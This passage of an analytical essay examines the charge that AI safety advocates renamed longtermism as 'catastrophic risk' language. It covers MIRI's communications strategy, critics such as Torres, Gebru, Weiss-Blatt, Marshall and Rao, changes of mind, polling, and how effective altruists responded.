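Donors hand over more discretion than legislators do. Someone who gives to a catastrophic risk fund lets its managers choose every grant, much as Carson's client relies on the tax adviser. In 2025, the average donor to the Emerging Challenges Fund, formerly the Longtermism Fund, gave about $690. If the fund matches Thornley's more optimistic estimate for reducing catastrophic risks, that sum has about one chance in thirteen of saving the life of someone now alive, compared with about two in thirteen if spent on malaria prevention. A donor who cares only about people now alive should choose malaria prevention, while one who also cares about future generations might reasonably choose the fund.

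So knowing the managers' view of the future could change some donors' decisions. The fund does better on disclosure, since the grants from its first round are public. But donors also need to know which grants, if any, make sense only to a longtermist, and they can't learn that from the fund's name. A short survey asking donors what they think the managers are trying to achieve would show whether the name has misled anyone.

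### "The watered-down version"

The best evidence that people in AI safety say less in public than they believe comes from a May 2024 post on communications strategy by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2024), which describes people who agree in private but give the public a "watered-down version". An opponent of California's AI bill SB 1047 quoted the remark.

In context, the remark is an argument for bluntness. MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) identifies its author as Gretta Duleba, the institute's communications manager. Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic and save her credibility, and she gave three reasons for refusing. She thought that so many organisations were already being diplomatic that nobody was taking the candid approach, and that audiences know when someone is manipulating them. Her main reason was that MIRI wants governments to shut down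 development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and she didn't believe a softened message could persuade them to do anything so drastic.

MIRI was making a claim about other people in the remark, so it would be unfair to quote it as a confession. MIRI also has a motive to believe that it has many silent allies, because its demand is unpopular.

The remark also concerns a different kind of reticence from the one in the rebrand charge. According to MIRI, these people agreed with its view of how dangerous AI is and perhaps of what governments should do. Duleba doesn't mention longtermism or FTX. If she is right, a legislator who heard the diluted message underestimated how frightened the speaker was, and could have had no idea that anyone was considering a shutdown. That may well have affected the legislator's decisions, but the hidden belief was about the next few decades.

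Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, gives a more detailed account in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including a superintelligence wiping us out in a process that could start within three years. Soares doesn't name the official or the guests, but the story shows how euphemism can misinform. A politician who knew less would have left thinking that an Iranian bomb was the worst thing these people feared.

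Soares also criticises friends who helped draft SB 1047. He had advised them to say much more explicitly that AI could cause extinction. The bill instead more or less required companies to file annual safety reports. Soares thinks this looked "fishy", because people who expected everyone to die would ask for more than paperwork. One drafter drew the opposite lesson, that the bill might have become law if they had watered it down slightly more. Soares concedes that the bill's failure fitted both theories.

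Asking for less than you want isn't necessarily evasive. Someone who wants a worldwide shutdown can sincerely think annual reports are better than nothing, and legislators are used to advocates who want to go further. Legislators voting on SB 1047 could also find out what its co-sponsor feared, because the Center for AI Safety had already published its warning about extinction.

Silence is harder to interpret. Leahy and Gabe, who want to stop progress towards artificial general intelligence, complain that they have seen very few people consistently call for a halt in public. Some of those who stay silent may be hiding their opinions, but many may think a halt is impossible or a mistake.

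MIRI also adapts its material to its audiences. Its strategy included a short popular book and a detailed online reference for the complications that the book would have to leave out. This is how selection for an audience ought to work, because readers can look up the missing detail, provided they know that something is missing.

### Why a speaker's motive might matter

Defenders of the new vocabulary can reply that a sound argument is sound whoever makes it. If screening DNA orders saves enough lives to justify the cost, that is true whether a longtermist or a life insurer worked out the figures. Neblo says that most liberal theorists take a similar view of politics in general. They hold that a policy that survives free and fair debate is legitimate, and that its supporters' private beliefs are their own business. The political theorist Judith Shklar even called hypocrisy "one of the few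 vices to bolster liberal democracy".

There is good reason for this tolerance. If people could argue only from their deepest motives, a Christian who supports overseas aid because of the Gospels would have to choose between preaching and keeping quiet. Rawls wanted such people to be able to join in, and Neblo admits that a strict rule of sincerity would be hard for many of them to accept.

But Neblo thinks the liberal view is too lenient toward insincere people. Almost every issue has a respectable argument on each side, so people can decide what they want first and find an argument afterwards. He cites research suggesting that politicians use polls this way, to find which reasons will win support for a policy they have already chosen. His example is someone who opposes affirmative action out of dislike for black people but talks in public only about fairness. The fairness argument might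 be good, but if everyone argued like this, public debate would no longer influence what anyone supported. Neblo compares such people to tax cheats, who benefit from a system that works only because others are honest.

Critics of AI safety have a more practical reason to care about motive. Most arguments about catastrophes depend partly on somebody's guess. A legislator can check Shulman and Thornley's multiplication but not their assumption about how much the precautions would reduce the risk. For figures like that, the legislator relies on the speaker's judgement.

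A speaker's motive affects how carefully they need to estimate a programme's benefits. Suppose that, counting only the eight billion people now alive, a programme must reduce the risk of extinction by a certain amount to be worth its cost. Someone who also counts a trillion future people equally would think it worth the cost even if it reduced the risk by less than a hundredth as much. They could overestimate the reduction by a factor of more than a hundred and still, by their own standards, have recommended the right programme. Voters who count only people now alive would then have paid more than a hundred times what it was worth to them.

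A longtermist's estimate may still be right, and the longtermist may have studied the question more closely than anyone else. But the legislator has a reason to get a second estimate from someone who would change their mind about the programme if the number were small.

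## Whether the new words or the charge changed anyone's mind

Both someone who renames a fund to escape a bad reputation and a critic who calls the new name a rebrand want to change what people think of the fund, but either may have failed. The new vocabulary might have won over some critics, the charge might have turned some people against AI safety, and the criticism might have changed how the accused talk. Any one of these could have happened without the other two.

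The most convincing evidence would be two dated statements by one person on the same question, from before and after the vocabulary changed, along with their own reason for changing their mind. The earlier statement would help distinguish converts from people who always feared AI, and the reason would help establish whether a critic who came round in 2023 was responding to the phrase "catastrophic risk" or to GPT-4. Nobody seems to have published a study that follows critics over time, so the only evidence is what a few of them have written. Most of these critics write about the subject regularly and would find it awkward to change sides, so if they haven't changed their minds, their views are weak evidence about their readers'.

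### Three critics since 2022

Émile Torres turned against effective altruism before FTX failed, so neither the scandal nor the new vocabulary can explain that break. In 2019 a colleague at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk told Torres that "Effective Altruism is the devil". Torres strongly disagreed at first but was "basically on board" a few months later.

Torres still feared AI in 2022, the year of the Salon article about selling longtermism. Tangermann's *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction* reports that Torres argued in *The Washington Post* that year that an artificial superintelligence could cause our extinction. Anyone who read only Torres's later warnings might wrongly conclude that AI safety campaigners had changed Torres's mind.

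The phrase "AI safety" has not softened Torres's opinion of the field. In *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), Torres admits that "safety" sounds good but argues that the field's ultimate aims, "as traditionally conceived", broadly favour human extinction. Torres takes an existential catastrophe to mean anything that prevents a future universe full of digital posthumans. On that definition, an "aligned" superintelligence, meaning one that doesn't cause an existential catastrophe, must bring that future about, and our species would probably not survive it. This may describe what some of the field's founders wanted, but it doesn't apply to a researcher who uses "alignment" to mean only that an AI does what people intend.

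Two weeks later Torres objected to another new label, "AI successionism", the belief that AI is humanity's rightful heir. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres complains that the term conceals how many people reject successionism but still want transformed, posthuman versions of themselves to replace our species. Vox had defined the term bluntly, with the words "Even if that means we go extinct". Torres's objection is that the label covers too few people. No change of wording seems likely to satisfy a critic who objects to the ideas themselves.

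Timnit Gebru has been just as consistent. In 2023 she wanted existing regulators to treat AI companies like any other business. In October 2026, after winning a Right Livelihood Award, she accused Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei of marketing faulty systems as "superintelligent" while lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she considers claims of existential risk overblown and says that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture". A month later she was a guest on a podcast. Introducing it in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Duran (2026) asked whether the apocalyptic story was a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power.

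Gebru now talks more about the heads of AI companies than about effective altruists, though her interviewers may have chosen the subject. Her main objection is that AI systems are much less capable than their makers claim. She doubts that the danger exists, so renaming it can't win her over.

In 2024 Nirit Weiss-Blatt accused the movement of using global poverty as bait for AI. The following year she made a new accusation, this time about its new vocabulary. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she wrote that "doomers" had learned to stop talking about "human extinction" by "superintelligence" and had adopted the "more palatable" language of national security and "catastrophic dual-use" (dual-use technology can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes). In her view, this let them bring back authoritarian proposals "under a new banner".

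That is nearly the rebrand charge, but with a different cause. Weiss-Blatt thinks the doomers changed their wording because the public had shifted from seeing AI as a threat to seeing it as an opportunity. She names Bankman-Fried among those who funded the movement and promoted its case about AI, but she doesn't connect his downfall with the new wording. She also gives no example of anyone who made the switch, and some of the best-known doomers never did. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), which the institute was still updating in December 2025, warns that building smarter-than-human AI this decade would cause "an unprecedented catastrophe", then immediately quotes the 2023 statement about the risk of extinction.

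Weiss-Blatt's article also suggests that few people had heard the charge. She had found little in-depth reporting on effective altruism or the Rationalists, and said journalists rarely mentioned the movements' biggest funders. She wanted reporters to ask who was giving each warning, what ideas had shaped it and who was paying for the work. Disguising these ties can't have changed the minds of readers who had never heard of them. She was writing a book on the subject, so she had some reason to think that others had neglected it. But Torres made a similar complaint in November 2026 in *The Media Is Failing Us*, which lists seven questions that every journalist covering superintelligence should be able to answer.

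### The ban that Torres shares with campaigners

Despite the hostility, Torres is fairly close to some AI safety campaigners on policy. In the October 2025 Truthdig review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Torres agreed with them that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, much as people building a road destroy an ant colony in their way. Torres thinks nobody is close to building one, but wants governments to ban all attempts permanently.

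Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Torres about whether anyone could ever control such a system. They believe that researchers can solve the problem in principle. Torres sees no reason to believe this, and quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares controlling such a system to building a perpetual motion machine. If a system keeps rewriting its own code, a guarantee of control would have to cover every future version. If each new version had one chance in a thousand of escaping control, the chance of getting through a thousand versions safely would be about 37%, and through five thousand, less than 1%.

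The comparison is not enough to support Torres's argument. A law of physics rules out perpetual motion, while Yampolskiy's remark is only an analogy. The risk might also fall from one version to the next if each system helped make its successor safer.

Torres's second argument for the ban is that success would be fatal too, because people like Yudkowsky would use a superintelligence to replace our species with posthumans. This argument depends on who controls the superintelligence, since a government that wanted to preserve humanity might use it differently. The essays of autumn 2026 repeat it, so Torres's reasons for a ban don't appear to have changed.

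On 23 September 2026, the day *AI Safety, Explained* appeared, the campaigner Andrea Miotti asked governments to act at once instead of waiting for "another warning shot". The title of Miotti's article in Time, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), would also describe Torres's policy. If a legislature voted on a ban now, Torres, Miotti and Yudkowsky could all support it. Torres and Yudkowsky would disagree later, if researchers persuaded governments that they had learned to control a superintelligence. Yudkowsky's institute has said it would then want humanity to build one, while Torres would keep the ban.

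None of this means Torres was persuaded. In the review, Torres supports halting the work out of love for humanity and the planet, explicitly not to give "AI safety" research time to catch up.

### Two essays of 17 September 2026

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned of human extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that leading figures in AI repeated the warning. One of them, Paul Christiano, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The word "irreversible" restores the distinction that Tom Barnes had feared "catastrophic" would blur. The alarm that followed led two writers to explain, on the same day, what they thought of the people behind such warnings.

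One was Josh Marshall, founder of the political news site Talking Points Memo. In *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*, published there, he admitted that he didn't know enough to settle the argument about AI and was trying to learn more. He had been loosely aware of effective altruism and Rationalism for a while, but they hadn't seemed connected to much that he cared about. Then he read in *The Wall Street Journal* that Coxon had spent formative years in London's Rationalist scene. Marshall was becoming preoccupied with how many prominent people in AI came from these overlapping groups, and thought the groups might be even more prominent among those who expect AI to wipe out humanity.

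Marshall called effective altruism, Rationalism and longtermism "ERL". He wondered how the Rationalists had acquired "exclusive branding rights" to a word that Descartes might have wanted. He thought the simplest version of effective altruism was good advice, since almost everyone would agree that people should choose charities and careers by looking at the facts. He objected to the preoccupation the Rationalists added with extinctions that might be centuries or even millions of years away. He wrote that "longtermism" was essentially the name MacAskill gave this preoccupation in 2017.

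He concluded that at least the popular versions of these philosophies were a mixture of "absurd and nonsensical ideas", and that finding so many doomers among their followers gave him "a lot of pause". But he added that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine".

Marshall is right about that. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a disaster, then hears twenty experts warn of one and raises the estimate to 30%. The reader later learns that all twenty belong to one circle and would have given the same warning whatever the evidence. The reader should then go back to 10%, because the warnings contained no information. Going down to zero would treat them as evidence that AI is safe. Even 10% may be too low, since people who become convinced of a danger for good reasons tend to seek out others working on it. Some of the overlap that worried Marshall would exist even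 if the philosophy had persuaded nobody.

If anyone dropped the word "longtermism" to keep outsiders from making the connection, it didn't stop Marshall. Within days of Coxon's warning, he linked his readers to a 2022 essay in which MacAskill explained the term. He made the connection through Coxon's biography and paid no attention to whether Coxon said "existential" or "catastrophic".

The blog's other posts from those weeks hint that its suspicions were growing. A week earlier, Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* had recommended the work of Marcus, a well-known AI sceptic. In October came Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, which opens with a complaint about being "collectively inundated" by the AI industry. The change from "dangers" to "scare" within a month suggests that learning about the movement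 made its warnings less persuasive, though headlines are thin evidence. Even so, the suspicion came from the movement's affiliations, and Marshall had not accused anyone of changing their words.

The other writer, the blogger Venkatesh Rao, had known the Rationalists for nearly twenty years. They had written guest posts for his blog, and some were his friends. He says he used to see them as they saw him, as "mostly harmless and ignorable". In *EA Safety* (2026), he writes that he now takes them seriously because they have become "too big and consequential to safely ignore".

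Rao treats all the labels as names for parts of one thing he calls the "EA formation", which includes philanthropy, Rationalism, longtermism, existential risk research, AI safety, AI governance and parts of the AI industry. He thinks it is pointless to argue about who is a member, and cares instead about whether a certain set of ideas and methods has shaped how a person makes decisions.

Rao objects to those methods. He thinks people in the formation reason about morality too abstractly, with too little experience of the world, and feel unusually obliged to act on their conclusions. In his view, they can quantify their uncertainty well but are bad at doubting the framework that produces the numbers. For instance, someone might lower their confidence in a forecast from 80% to 60% without asking who gave them the job of deciding which futures matter. When another moral tradition recognizes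 something their calculation can't account for, he says, they tend to analyze the problem further when they should limit where they use the method. This would matter little if they were only a school of philosophy, but they set out to redirect careers, institutions and money, and increasingly to shape AI, so he wants other people to check their power.

Rao expects to find the same habits of thought under any name, so an organisation can't reassure him by dropping "longtermism". But he doesn't accuse it of deceit for dropping the word. He describes the formation's stated objectives as generally good and credits his friends in it with integrity "equaling or exceeding my own". His essay shows that someone can believe all the labels belong together without accepting the rebrand charge.

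The breadth of the category is also its weakness. Vanessa, the safety researcher who told Barnes she was not a longtermist, might belong to the formation because of how she weighs probabilities, but Rao gives no clear way to tell. His own change is easier to identify. He had always disagreed with the movement's foundational ideas, but he changed his mind about how much they mattered. He plainly gives the movement's power as his reason, though the evidence for his earlier attitude is mostly his own memory.

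### People who came round, and why

The clearest change of mind in favour of AI safety came from inside effective altruism. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, told AFP at an effective altruism conference in October 2026 that he had been sceptical when AI became one of the movement's major causes, and had found it "a little bit off-putting". In the AFP report, which eNCA published, he now says "I was totally wrong about it" and credits the movement's pioneers with getting people to take the issue seriously.

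Brandes doesn't say what persuaded him. AI's progress is an obvious possible reason, but AFP quotes nothing from him about it. The new wording is unlikely to have persuaded him, because the cause itself had put him off. He was also friendly enough towards effective altruism to attend its conference, so his change of mind can't show what would persuade Gebru or Torres.

Some outsiders accept part of the movement's case under its old names. AlgorithmWatch criticises both longtermism and effective altruism, but in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) it says it agrees with longtermism that long-term risks matter, and with effective altruism that people should use evidence to achieve "genuine positive impact". Without an earlier statement for comparison, this isn't evidence that the organisation changed its mind.

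The subtitle of the psychologist Steven Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) refers to "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". A critic who draws that distinction can approve of AI safety without agreeing any more with people who predict extinction. If those people adopted the term "AI safety" to make their predictions more acceptable, it did not persuade readers like Pinker.

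Some critics doubt what AI can do. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes the podcaster Will Menaker, who answered a discussion of advanced AI by asking what would happen if China developed "time travel or warp speed" first. It also quotes the journalist Tyler Austin Harper, who wrote that large language models will never "understand" anything. Progress in AI could in principle prove such critics wrong, so it should matter more to them than new vocabulary such as a fund's new name, which has no bearing on their argument. None of the critics discussed here has said that progress in AI won them over to AI safety.

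People within effective altruism appeal to the field's record, as in the forum post *The AI people have been right a lot*, but the post didn't settle the argument there. One commenter pointed out that malaria nets look much less valuable if AI kills everyone within a few years. Another expected the coming decades to bring something between extinction and plenty for everyone, so improving people's lives would still matter a lot. There was also doubt about whether the AI safety community had achieved much with governments or in understanding how models work.

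Torres believes that opinion is moving the other way, towards the TESCREAL critique, and cites Gary Marcus. In October 2026 Marcus reacted with horror to Elon Musk's description of humanity as a "biological bootloader" for superintelligence, a small program that only starts a bigger one, and wrote that Torres had "long warned" of this. Marcus was already a critic of AI, so his reaction is a change of emphasis at most. Torres also points to Dario Amodei's prediction that superintelligence could let people upload their minds to computers within years. If Torres is right about the trend, opinion is moving because powerful people have begun describing their hopes bluntly, which counts against the theory that the movement survives by hiding them.

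### What polls can and can't add

The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism in September 2026 gave hostile accounts of the movement a far larger audience than Torres or Weiss-Blatt had ever reached. The campaign doesn't seem to have reassured people about AI. Nolan and Forlini write that anti-AI sentiment appears to have grown since it began, and cite the Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

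One poll can't show growth, and Coxon's resignation came in the same month, so the attacks may have had no effect. The poll is also nearly useless for studying critics. If one American in a hundred had followed the dispute about vocabulary, a poll of 1,000 people would include about ten of them. Even if all ten changed their minds, the result would move by about one percentage point, well within the poll's margin of error.

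### How the accused responded

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, has responded to the scrutiny by explaining the movement under its own name. He told AFP that "people are curious to learn about us now". The movement had grown steadily until 2022 and then had several difficult years after FTX, but attendance at its October conference convinced him that it was "on an up right now". Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement had no leader, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

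Unlike Robinson, Dario Amodei now distances himself from effective altruism, AFP reports. The same administration was attacking both of them, but Amodei runs a company, while Robinson's job is to promote the movement.

Robinson was responding to sudden attention, mostly about AI and the movement's influence, not to a complaint about renamed funds. His openness about effective altruism also doesn't mean that anyone is bringing back "longtermism". The funders' 2023 name changes came before Barnes accused them of acting for reputational reasons, so his criticism can't have caused the changes. It might have encouraged later candour, such as Open Philanthropy's public explanation of why it renamed its AI programme. Daniela Amodei also gave a fuller answer about effective altruism after critics attacked her first one. But neither has said that criticism was the reason.

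Some effective altruists want to claim AI for the movement more openly. The forum post *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* describes the movement as "intellectually adrift" and urges it to help society through the arrival of artificial general intelligence. The movement would work on culture and institutions as well as on alignment and engineered pandemics, as part of what the post calls a "second Enlightenment".

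Critics could use the same post's claim that, even for AI safety alone, "EA-types are way more valuable" than technical alignment researchers from outside the movement. If so, people's wider outlook makes a real difference to how they do the work, and a legislator choosing an adviser has good reason to ask about it.
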